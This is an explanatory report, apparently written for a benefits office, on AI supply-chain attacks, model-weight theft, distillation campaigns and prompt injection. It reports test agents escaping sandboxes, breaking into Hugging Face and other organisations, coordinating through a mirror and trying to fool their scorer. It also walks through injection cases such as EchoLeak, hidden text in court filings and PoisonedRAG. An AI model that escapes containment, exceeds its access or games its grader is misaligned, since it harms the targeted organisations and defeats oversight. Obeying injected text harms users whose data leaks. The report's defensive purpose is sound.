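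PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs Python packages to check them for malware. The package stole that system's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

The figure of 15 is a poor estimate of how many systems a determined criminal could reach this way, because the model's target was a company that did not exist and at least some of the systems that ran the package were automated scanners. A criminal would choose a package name that real staff were likely to install. The benefits office can reduce that risk by searching its manuals and installation scripts for unregistered package names, including misspellings.

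Anthropic found this breach and two other intrusions only after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access. But the agents could reach an internal mirror, a server that held approved copies of software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the mirror's software to reach the internet.

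The agents also used the mirror to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority took part. Many of the agents that exchanged messages had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them.

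*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a statement from Hugging Face, which believed that the agents' goal was to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the main goal was to learn how the scoring program worked. Their evidence is better, because they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the goal from the agents' actions. But they delegated much of the work of reading the transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

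The agents began with login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. One agent found 14 in one public dataset and confirmed that they allowed changes to the users' accounts. Another uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose their own credentials while processing it. Later uploads made the servers run the agents' commands. As with pickle files, software that should only have read data carried out instructions hidden in it.

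According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Starting from one server, they gained administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. On 13 July they altered a private code repository and submitted the change as a draft for review. Nobody merged the change into the main code or released it.

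Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and says checks found the company's published software clean. The company later identified five customer datasets that the agents had accessed, all apparently connected with the tests. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that these findings have limits because the agents obtained permission to make changes. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to open stores of credentials and keys, but the agents read one containing 136 keys.

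An agency that downloaded a model on 12 July would not have heard about the intrusion until Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. If the agency, or another one it trusts, had recorded the model's hash before the attack, it could check the downloaded file against that hash without relying on Hugging Face's investigation. A hash displayed on the hub is weaker evidence, because an intruder who can replace a model may also be able to replace its hash.

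The exposed tokens are a more ordinary danger, because anyone who finds a model publisher's token can upload an altered model under that publisher's name without breaking into the hub. Hugging Face's servers can't distinguish the upload from a genuine one. An agency should therefore ask its suppliers how they store their publishing credentials, as well as which hub they use.

### Why altered weights are hard to inspect

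Comparing versions is less useful for finding a backdoor in a model than in a conventional program. A programmer who compares two versions of a program can read the changed lines and work out what each one does. The same comparison for a model produces a list of changed numbers, called weights, and a person cannot tell from reading them how the model behaves. Even a short, harmless training run can change billions of weights slightly, so the changes that create a backdoor do not stand out.

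Testing the model's behaviour is more practical, but the agency has to test the version it will run. Many organisations quantise a model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Batzolis and colleagues warn that a model can seem harmless at full precision but behave differently after quantisation.

In a simplified example, quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest tenth, so 0.149 becomes 0.1 and 0.151 becomes 0.2. Rounding increases the difference between the two weights from 0.002 to 0.1. An attacker who moves many weights just across such boundaries can change the quantised model a lot while hardly affecting the original. A benefits office that tests the full model and then installs a quantised version to save money would miss the change.

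The files around the weights can also change what users see. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered a settings file and the wrapper, which is the code that prepares a model's input and formats its output. Together, the two altered files changed the final output of 15 models without changing their weights. In the benefits office, such a wrapper could replace a correct sentence in a draft after the model had written it.

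The stealthiest version of that attack is difficult in practice because it needs a secret key on the victim's system when the model runs, and the attacker would have to find a way to put it there. Altering only the wrapper needs no key, but Arif and colleagues found that version easy to detect. An agency could catch it by reviewing the wrapper as it would any other program.

### What the defences miss

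A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since. It would expose a model that an intruder had swapped on a hub, provided the publisher kept the key elsewhere. If the publisher's build system holds both the signing key and the publishing token, an intruder like the one at LiteLLM can sign the malware too. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained signing keys from Hugging Face and from OpenAI's own mirror and used them to forge login tokens. Batzolis and colleagues write that developers have not widely adopted a standard for signing models, so users have no way to check the integrity of many models. A signature also doesn't rule out a backdoor, since a company that has unknowingly trained on poisoned data will still sign the resulting model.

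Pinning means installing one chosen version of a component until somebody decides to change it. One of LiteLLM's maintainers wrote in *Tell HN*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, that organisations running its ready-made proxy server were protected because the developers had pinned the versions inside it. An office that fetched the latest version once a day, at a random time, had a one in eight chance of doing so during the three-hour window. Pins also need to cover the packages that other packages bring in. Pinning to a hash is safer than pinning to a version label, because an attacker may be able to attach the same label to a different file.

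Pinned software goes out of date, which is a problem when attackers are exploiting known flaws faster. The office could wait a week before installing ordinary updates and let staff approve urgent security fixes immediately. The delay would have avoided both malicious versions of LiteLLM, but it would not stop an attacker who disguised a malicious release as an urgent fix.

Formats that cannot run code, such as safetensors, do not protect against a backdoor in the weights or a malicious script in the same repository. The office should therefore refuse both pickle files and any model that needs the publisher's code to load, unless someone has reviewed that code.

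An inventory of components can greatly shorten the search for affected systems, though it doesn't block an attack. With an accurate inventory, an office could have found any copies of LiteLLM 1.82.7 or 1.82.8 in minutes. The US National Security Agency recommends inventories for both AI and ordinary software, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. Batzolis and colleagues warn that attackers can forge inventories, and that a very detailed one can help an attacker who obtains it. An inventory made at installation will omit anything a script downloads later, as in the fake OpenAI repository.

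An internal mirror gives an agency one place to check software before its systems can install it. But a mirror that automatically fetches and stores whatever its users request will also copy malicious releases. The mirror is also a single point of failure. OpenAI found an intruder's account on its mirror on 5 July, took the server offline and restarted its cyber tests two days later. By 8 July, agents were getting out through a different flaw. The next day, agents made the mirror store their own file under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the substitute, but a system that requested the trusted file could have received the substitute instead.

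Isolated loading means opening a new model or package on a machine that has no internet access, no valuable credentials and no connection to the office's other systems. A malicious pickle file may still run there, but there is little for it to steal. The security company in Anthropic's incident ran unknown packages on a scanner that held working credentials, so the isolation was incomplete. OpenAI's agents escaped from sandboxes through a service that OpenAI had deliberately left accessible.

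Isolation is also hard to maintain once a model is in use. To use the model, the benefits office must connect it to the case store, even though testing may have missed a backdoor.

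## Model theft by intrusion and by copying outputs

Some attackers want to steal a model rather than corrupt it. They can break in and copy the weights, or they can pose as customers, send the service millions of questions, and train another model on the answers.

### What stolen weights are worth

A thief can run a stolen model without most of its owner's safeguards. The filters that an AI company puts around its service to catch dangerous questions and answers are separate programs, so a thief who takes only the weights doesn't get them. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, but a thief can undo much of that with further training. Hardware is more of an obstacle, because a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs a terabyte of memory, or at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each.

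A thief can also study the copy for weaknesses. The owner's service may block an account after a few dozen suspicious requests, but the thief can test millions of inputs on a private copy and then use the successful ones against the live service.

*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report on protecting data centres, warns that thieves can create vulnerabilities in a stolen model and bias its outputs. The altered copy would harm the owner's users only if the thief put it back on the owner's machines or got somebody to install it. The report also lists the loss of sensitive training data, which is probably the most serious consequence for a public agency.

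### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are large files, so copying them takes time. A trillion parameters at one byte each make 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The transfer takes:

- at 1 gigabit per second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours
- at 1 megabit per second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

An intruder could copy the whole model in one evening at the faster rate but would need three months at the slower one, which gives the security team time to notice. The owner can impose the slower rate because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. If the benefits office's assistant writes 10,000 drafts a day of 4,000 characters each, it sends out about 40 megabytes a day, an average of less than 4 kilobits per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second would allow more than 250 times that traffic.

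A cap on outgoing data protects a large AI company less, because the cap must allow for the company's normal output. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out 32 megabits per second. At that rate, an intruder could copy a one-terabyte model in about three days. The company would need to limit each group of machines separately, or allow only text out.

Such limits protect small files poorly, and a public agency's own models are usually small:

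| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| Model with 8 billion parameters | 8 gigabytes | 64 seconds | 18 hours |
| Adapter | 100 megabytes | Under 1 second | 13 minutes |

The adapter is the worst case for the benefits office because anyone can download the base model. The thief needs only the extra weights that the office trained on its case files, which someone could copy in minutes.

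A thief can also cut the transfer from 93 days to 46 by storing each weight in half a byte, though this lowers the model's quality somewhat. An insider can avoid the network by copying the weights to a portable disk.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, examined what it would take to protect the weights of the most advanced models. Its report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, set out five security levels, each matched to the attackers it should withstand:

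| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The scale depends on attackers' abilities, so a data centre can drop a level even if its defences don't change. If ARTEX gives amateurs professional skills, as the FBI's warning implies, defences that met level 1 in 2024 may no longer meet it.

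Level 5 requires much more than a well-run office network. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that divide the system into strictly separated areas and connect some of them through data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. An operator could load weights into a protected area through a diode, and the weights could not leave by the same route. The service still has to send answers out, so the design also relies on mathematically verified rules for what may cross between areas.

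Securing the weights does not protect the knowledge of how to build the model. RAND points out in a companion report that this knowledge is much harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

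Public reports are a poor guide to how often anyone steals model weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. After Anthropic's test models broke into organisations' systems, Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A company that discovers a theft may also prefer not to tell its customers and investors.

### Copying a model through its answers

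Model extraction, the reconstruction of a model from its replies to queries, can be exact when the model is simple. Suppose a benefits office scores claims by multiplying 20 facts about each claim by fixed weights and adding a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

This model has 21 unknown numbers, so an attacker who can submit invented claims and see the exact scores needs only 21 well-chosen claims to solve for all of them, just as two points determine a straight line. A real claimant learns much less because she sees only whether the office reviewed her claim, and each extra query requires another claim in somebody's name. An agency can therefore make extraction far harder by hiding the score, and it loses little by doing so.

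Nobody can solve for the weights of a large language model from its answers. A trillion one-byte parameters contain 8 trillion bits. Even 150 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would contain at most about 2.5 trillion bits. But a competitor only needs a model that behaves similarly, not one with the same weights.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can produce such a model. The developer sends many prompts to a "teacher" model, saves the answers, and adjusts a "student" model to predict those answers as accurately as possible. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

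The copy is partial because the student model learns only from the prompts its developer sent and the answers the teacher model happened to give. If the teacher does something once in 100 tries, the student's developer must repeat the prompt about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. A backdoor with a secret trigger would probably not carry over, since the developer wouldn't know to include the trigger in a prompt.

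The student model also needs abilities of its own. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks. The initial training on bulk text still requires enormous computing power. The Chinese developer Zhipu was behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model in November, and a source said that new US limits on overseas computing could delay it further. The limits would matter much less if distillation could replace that computing.

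Developers particularly want a teacher model's reasoning traces, the working it writes before its final answer. When the teacher drafts a decision on a claim, its trace might show it checking the payslips, applying the income limit and then approving the claim. This gives a student model hundreds of tokens to imitate instead of the single word "approve", and a method it can use on other claims. AI companies therefore hide or summarise the traces.

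### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used proxy services, which resell access through networks of accounts. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

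Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover periods of very different lengths. The daily averages below assume that "between May and July" means three full months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
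| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student model learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build its training systems. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some customers' questions to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of those exchanges for training.

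Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, citing 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts from 22 April to 5 June. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes the letter. The 28.8 million exchanges overlap with the 151 million in the table, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. They average about 26 per account per day, which an ordinary office worker could reach, so a limit on each account would miss much of such a campaign.

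OpenAI disclosed a smaller campaign on 30 September. Its systems send a model's reasoning to the customer's computer in encrypted form, and the customer's software returns it with the next request. Attackers took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another conversation to write it out. They did not break the encryption or get into a database, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Anthropic found Moonshot and DeepSeek using nearly the same method on Claude.

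Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from over 4,000 users, about four each, during spikes on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI gave no success rate. It linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign but was not sure that all the operators belonged to one group. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports more than 15,000 users, a broader count that includes related activity.

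Google cited an attack that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. OpenAI counted requests that matched one extraction technique, while Anthropic counted all the traffic it attributed to a company's campaign, so these totals do not show that Anthropic's models were copied over a thousand times as much as its rivals'.

### Attribution and the companies' replies

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" about who ran the February campaigns. It matched internet addresses and details attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case fitted the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. Outsiders can't easily check the attribution because Anthropic holds the account records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. OpenAI's separate finding about Moonshot strengthens that part of the case.

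Moonshot denied that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and attributed them to changes in the model's design. Alibaba did not respond when the Chinese newspaper Global Times asked about the June letter. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) identifies him as a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors and training on them.

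Anthropic's account of the traffic and a denial that distillation explains the model's gains could both be true. Moonshot could have collected millions of answers and still owed most of Kimi K3's improvement to its design. Determining how much the copying contributed would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only Moonshot can do.

The evidence for later allegations is weaker. In October The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to train their newest models. IBTimes UK notes that the report rests largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has published logs or training data to support it. Similar answers from two models would not prove copying either, since both may have learned from the same web pages.

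### The US government's response

In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Kratsios promised to share intelligence with AI companies and help them coordinate their defences. A Lawfare commentator was "underwhelmed" by the plan. TechRadar reported that the State Department also told its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments.

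In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. Five of the six companies are also on Anthropic's September list. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the agencies judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

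Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft, but none had followed by mid-October. By then, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). The list restricts exports to named companies. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of certain overseas data centres, which limits their computing power but not their access to American models' answers.

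### Theft, breach of contract or competition

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* notes. When US officials complained in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, but breaking those terms is not the same as theft. US developers have also taken material without permission. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for more than $3 billion over its alleged copying of song lyrics to train Claude, which Anthropic defends as fair use.

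One argument for treating distillation as a national-security matter, made by Anthropic, is that a copied model gains dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. Anthropic says that in its own research a distilled model could help with biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges had little to do with either. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because a student model that learns to reason well can apply the skill to subjects the prompts never mentioned. Just Security published a proposal for escalating sanctions on the grounds that companies' technical defences have not been enough.

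Governments can resolve much of the disagreement by treating how someone gained access to a model separately from how they used its answers. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards and stolen access keys is fraud, whatever the fraudster asks the model. A company that pays for an account under its own name and trains on the answers has a contractual dispute with the supplier. Both can be model theft under the definition used here, but only the fraud gives police an obvious reason to act.

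Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new technical defences cut the data distillers collected by about 90 to 99%. The figure can include only the distillers Anthropic recognised. Sources in the reporting on GPT-6 Astra said the restrictions pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI, so some of the copying may have moved there. Developers can also buy conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, which Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes as hard to prevent. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can win the contest against distillers.

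### What theft means for a public agency

The benefits office loses nothing if someone copies an open-weight base model from its servers, because anyone can download the same file from the publisher. But if the office has fine-tuned the model on past decisions, a fraudster could use a stolen copy to learn which claims the office tends to approve, and the model may have memorised details from the letters.

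The distillation campaigns also expose data from agencies that own no model. Anthropic says DeepSeek forwarded requests to it from a technician working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence, and that these requests included live passwords for a government database. Moonshot forwarded surveillance footage from a user who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Neither user was likely to know that a US company was receiving the data.

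A British or Canadian agency could lose data the same way if it uses a model through a cheap reseller that saves conversations and sells them. The agency can reduce this risk by buying access directly from the developer or a known cloud company, and by requiring a contract that lists every company that processes its queries. It should also protect its access keys, since proxy services use keys stolen from legitimate organisations to send distillation queries.

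### Recovering memorised case files

A model has memorised a record if training made it much more likely to produce the record's exact wording. Suppose an office fine-tunes a model on a letter that gives a claimant's name and six-digit reference number. An attacker who types the name and the words "reference number" may get the real digits back. The risk grows if the same details appear in ten letters, because training adjusts the model's weights for each appearance.

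Wang and Luan distinguish this attack, training-data extraction, from membership inference, in which the attacker tries only to find out whether a known record was in the training data. The attacker usually looks at the model's loss. If the loss on a letter is much lower than on similar letters the model has never seen, the letter was probably in the training data. An attacker can combine the two attacks by having the model generate large amounts of text, then using the membership test to pick out passages the model has probably memorised.

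Stealing the weights makes these attacks much easier. A thief who has the file can calculate the probability of each of the one million possible reference numbers and pick the most likely one. Someone who can test only 100 numbers a day through the office's service would need about 27 years to try them all, and the service probably wouldn't reveal the probabilities. A model distilled from the service's answers is less dangerous in this respect, since it is unlikely to contain a number that the service never gave out.

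The office can measure the danger before it puts a model into use. Staff add invented claimants with random reference numbers to the training data, then check how highly the model ranks each number among the million possibilities. A given number would land in the top ten by chance only once in 100,000 tries, so if several do, the model is memorising individual records. A good result does not prove that every real letter is safe, because an unusual letter or one that appears many times may be easier to memorise than the invented ones.

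### Defences against each route

Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting weights against intruders and insiders with strong access controls, logs that nobody can alter and programmes to detect insider threats. The office could require two people to approve any export of a model file and keep the logs on a system that model administrators can't change. It can also run the model on machines with no general internet access and let only finished drafts out. Someone can copy an adapter out in minutes even over a slow connection, so the office should set an alarm for any attempt to read the file outside a scheduled start-up.

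A model's owner has to look at groups of accounts as well as single ones to detect copying through queries. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and repetitive prompts across accounts, and it can require users to prove their identity when it suspects resale or access from an unsupported country. It also summarises Claude's reasoning and stops new accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a common way to expose the full reasoning. But identity checks deter some honest customers, and developers who want to inspect the model's reasoning get only a summary.

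Weaker or older models need the same protection. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model because their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which are closed to the general public.

An agency can guard against copying more easily if its assistant serves only its own caseworkers. It knows who they are, can set a daily limit well above what a person could use, and can investigate anyone who reaches it. A service open to the public needs looser checks, so the agency should not run it on a model fine-tuned on confidential files.

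Keeping sensitive records out of the training data protects them against both kinds of theft. The office can replace names, addresses and reference numbers with placeholders before fine-tuning, with little loss of performance, because the model doesn't need a claimant's address to learn how to apply an income limit. Placeholders don't give complete protection, though, because a letter about a rare illness in a small village can identify its writer without her name.

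Retrieval avoids both this problem and the risk of poisoned fine-tuning data. The office can delete a file from the document store on request, whereas the only reliable way to remove a record from a model's weights is to retrain the model without it. A thief who copies the weights gets no case files, although the running assistant can still read them.

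## Attacks on AI systems in use

The benefits office's assistant has access to confidential case files and reads letters from anyone who writes in. An attacker can exploit that combination through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model reads. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST by the US think tank FDD, points out that the attacker needs no access to government systems.

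### Why a model can't separate instructions from data

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. If its input consists of the tokens t₁ to tₙ, it calculates:

P(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

In the benefits office, the first few hundred tokens might be the standing instructions, the next few hundred the claimant's letter, and the rest her case file. The model processes them all as one sequence. The office can add a heading that tells the model to treat the letter only as evidence, but the heading is part of the same sequence. It makes the model less likely to obey an instruction in the letter, but the model may still do so.

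Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, which developers can fix by sending the database the command and the user's text separately, so that it never runs the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone with little authority can trick it into using its greater authority on their behalf.

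Developers can make prompt injection harder by marking outside text or by training models to prioritise the operator's instructions. David C is warier of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Researchers have often broken published defences by adapting their attacks to them.

### A hidden instruction in a claimant's letter

Suppose the claimant whose employer cut her hours uploads her letter as a PDF. Below her signature, she has added a line of white text on the white page, instructing any AI system to report that staff have already verified her payslips. A caseworker who opens the letter can't see the line, but the software that extracts the text passes it to the model with everything else. White text would disappear if she printed and posted the letter, though tiny or faint print might survive the scan.

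The model may not follow the hidden line. If it does, the draft will contain a statement that staff have verified the payslips, and a hurried caseworker may skip that check.

The same trick could do far more harm if the office had given the assistant wider powers. Each row of this table adds one power to those above it.

| What the assistant can do | What a hidden instruction could cause |
|---|---|
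| Read one claimant's file and write a draft | A misleading draft on that claim |
| Read every claimant's file | Another person's details in the draft |
| Change case records | A new bank account on somebody else's claim |
| Send messages or open web pages | Copies of case files sent to the attacker |

An attacker can steal files through an assistant only if the assistant can read them and has a way to send them out. An assistant that searches the web but reads no confidential files has little to leak. One that reads every file but can only put drafts in a caseworker's queue is safer than it would be with an email account, but if the caseworker approves a reply to the attacker that contains another person's details, the office will still send them out.

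FDD argues that most failures of AI agents are "authority failures", in which an agent had permission to do something it should never have been allowed to do. It recommends that designers start by identifying unacceptable outcomes and make them impossible. The office controls whether the assistant can change a bank account, even though it can't be sure whether the model will obey a hidden instruction.

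### Hidden instructions in court filings

Courts have already received documents like this letter. In May 2026 a labour judge in the Brazilian state of Pará ruled on a petition that contained hidden instructions for AI. Galileu, an AI tool used in Brazil's labour courts, detected the text, blocked it from being processed and alerted the user. The judge then examined the text himself before acting, according to AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026), a translated statement from the court that developed the tool. OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026) reports that two lawyers were fined.

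The hidden text told the AI to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge its documents. Contesting a petition is the job of the defendant's lawyers, so the instruction may have been meant for AI software used by the defence, although the OECD's AI-generated summary says the aim was to influence judicial decisions. If it was meant for the defence, it probably had no effect, because the defendant defaulted. The judge then partly upheld the claim, according to an article published by OAB-MT, the bar association of the state of Mato Grosso.

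Galileu detected another hidden instruction in Bahia, and the court fined the lawyer responsible, according to OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). A Connecticut court sanctioned a plaintiff for hiding instructions in his filings, even though the court does not use AI, according to OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026). People evidently try this without knowing whether any model will read the document. Agencies should therefore expect hidden instructions as soon as they start using AI to process letters, and perhaps before.

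All three cases became public because somebody noticed the injected text. They are good evidence that people attempt injection against public bodies, but not of how often it succeeds. The account of Galileu's performance in Pará also comes from the court that built the system, and gives no figure for the hidden instructions Galileu misses.

### Flaws in widely used assistants

The best-documented flaw of this kind is EchoLeak, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security discovered it in January 2025. An outsider could obtain confidential data by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything.

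*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Microsoft Copilot that began with an email to an employee. The email looked like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's injection filter missed it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal files. It then followed the email's instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft had restricted images to approved domains, but the request passed through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

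Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the discovery, and said it knew of no attacks using it against customers. The only known thefts took place in the researchers' own tests, although Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in production. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, but its score in the US national vulnerability database is 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

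A second Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, became public in June 2026. It could expose emails, stored files and one-time login codes if a victim clicked a crafted link. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, warned that security filters might not catch the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft domain. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that the security company Varonis called the flaw critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5, partly because the victim had to click. That requirement protects a large department less than it protects one person, because an attacker who sends the link to 1,000 employees needs only one of them to click.

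Microsoft has also fixed SearchLeak. An agency that buys such a product gets fixes like these without doing anything, but until the supplier makes them, the agency can do little except limit what the assistant can access.

### Success rates and the number of attempts

ShadowLeak, a related attack, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. A hidden instruction in an email made the tool search the user's Gmail inbox for sensitive data and send it to the attacker. Researchers reported a 100% success rate in repeated tests, but that figure describes one crafted attack on one product and doesn't indicate how often a typical prompt injection works.

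A success rate is also hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 against a set of strong injection attacks. About 5% succeeded when the attacker had one attempt, about a third with ten attempts, and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance, the rate would have reached about 40% after ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and over 99% after 100. The lower observed rates suggest that some kinds of attack almost always failed while others succeeded easily. Anthropic has since released several newer models, so these rates are not current, but repeated attempts probably help an attacker against those models too.

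A claimant gets few attempts, because each one requires another letter and she learns only what the office decides. Someone with a private copy of the same model can test wording without these limits. If that person posts a successful template online, thousands of claimants could use it on their first try.

### Poisoned retrieval stores

Using retrieval instead of fine-tuning keeps case files out of the model's weights, but it gives attackers another target, the document store. A retrieval program ranks documents by how well they match a question and passes the top few to the model. An attacker who wants to control the answer to one question has to plant documents that outrank only the genuine ones on that subject, however large the store is.

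In 2024 Wei Zou, Runpeng Geng and colleagues tested an attack called PoisonedRAG on language models that answer questions using documents retrieved from a store. They planted five texts for each target question in stores of millions of documents, and the models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. If a program passes five documents to the model and the attacker wrote all five, the model receives no genuine source. The researchers knew the questions in advance and could add texts directly, whereas a real attacker would have to guess what staff will ask and find a way to get texts into the store.

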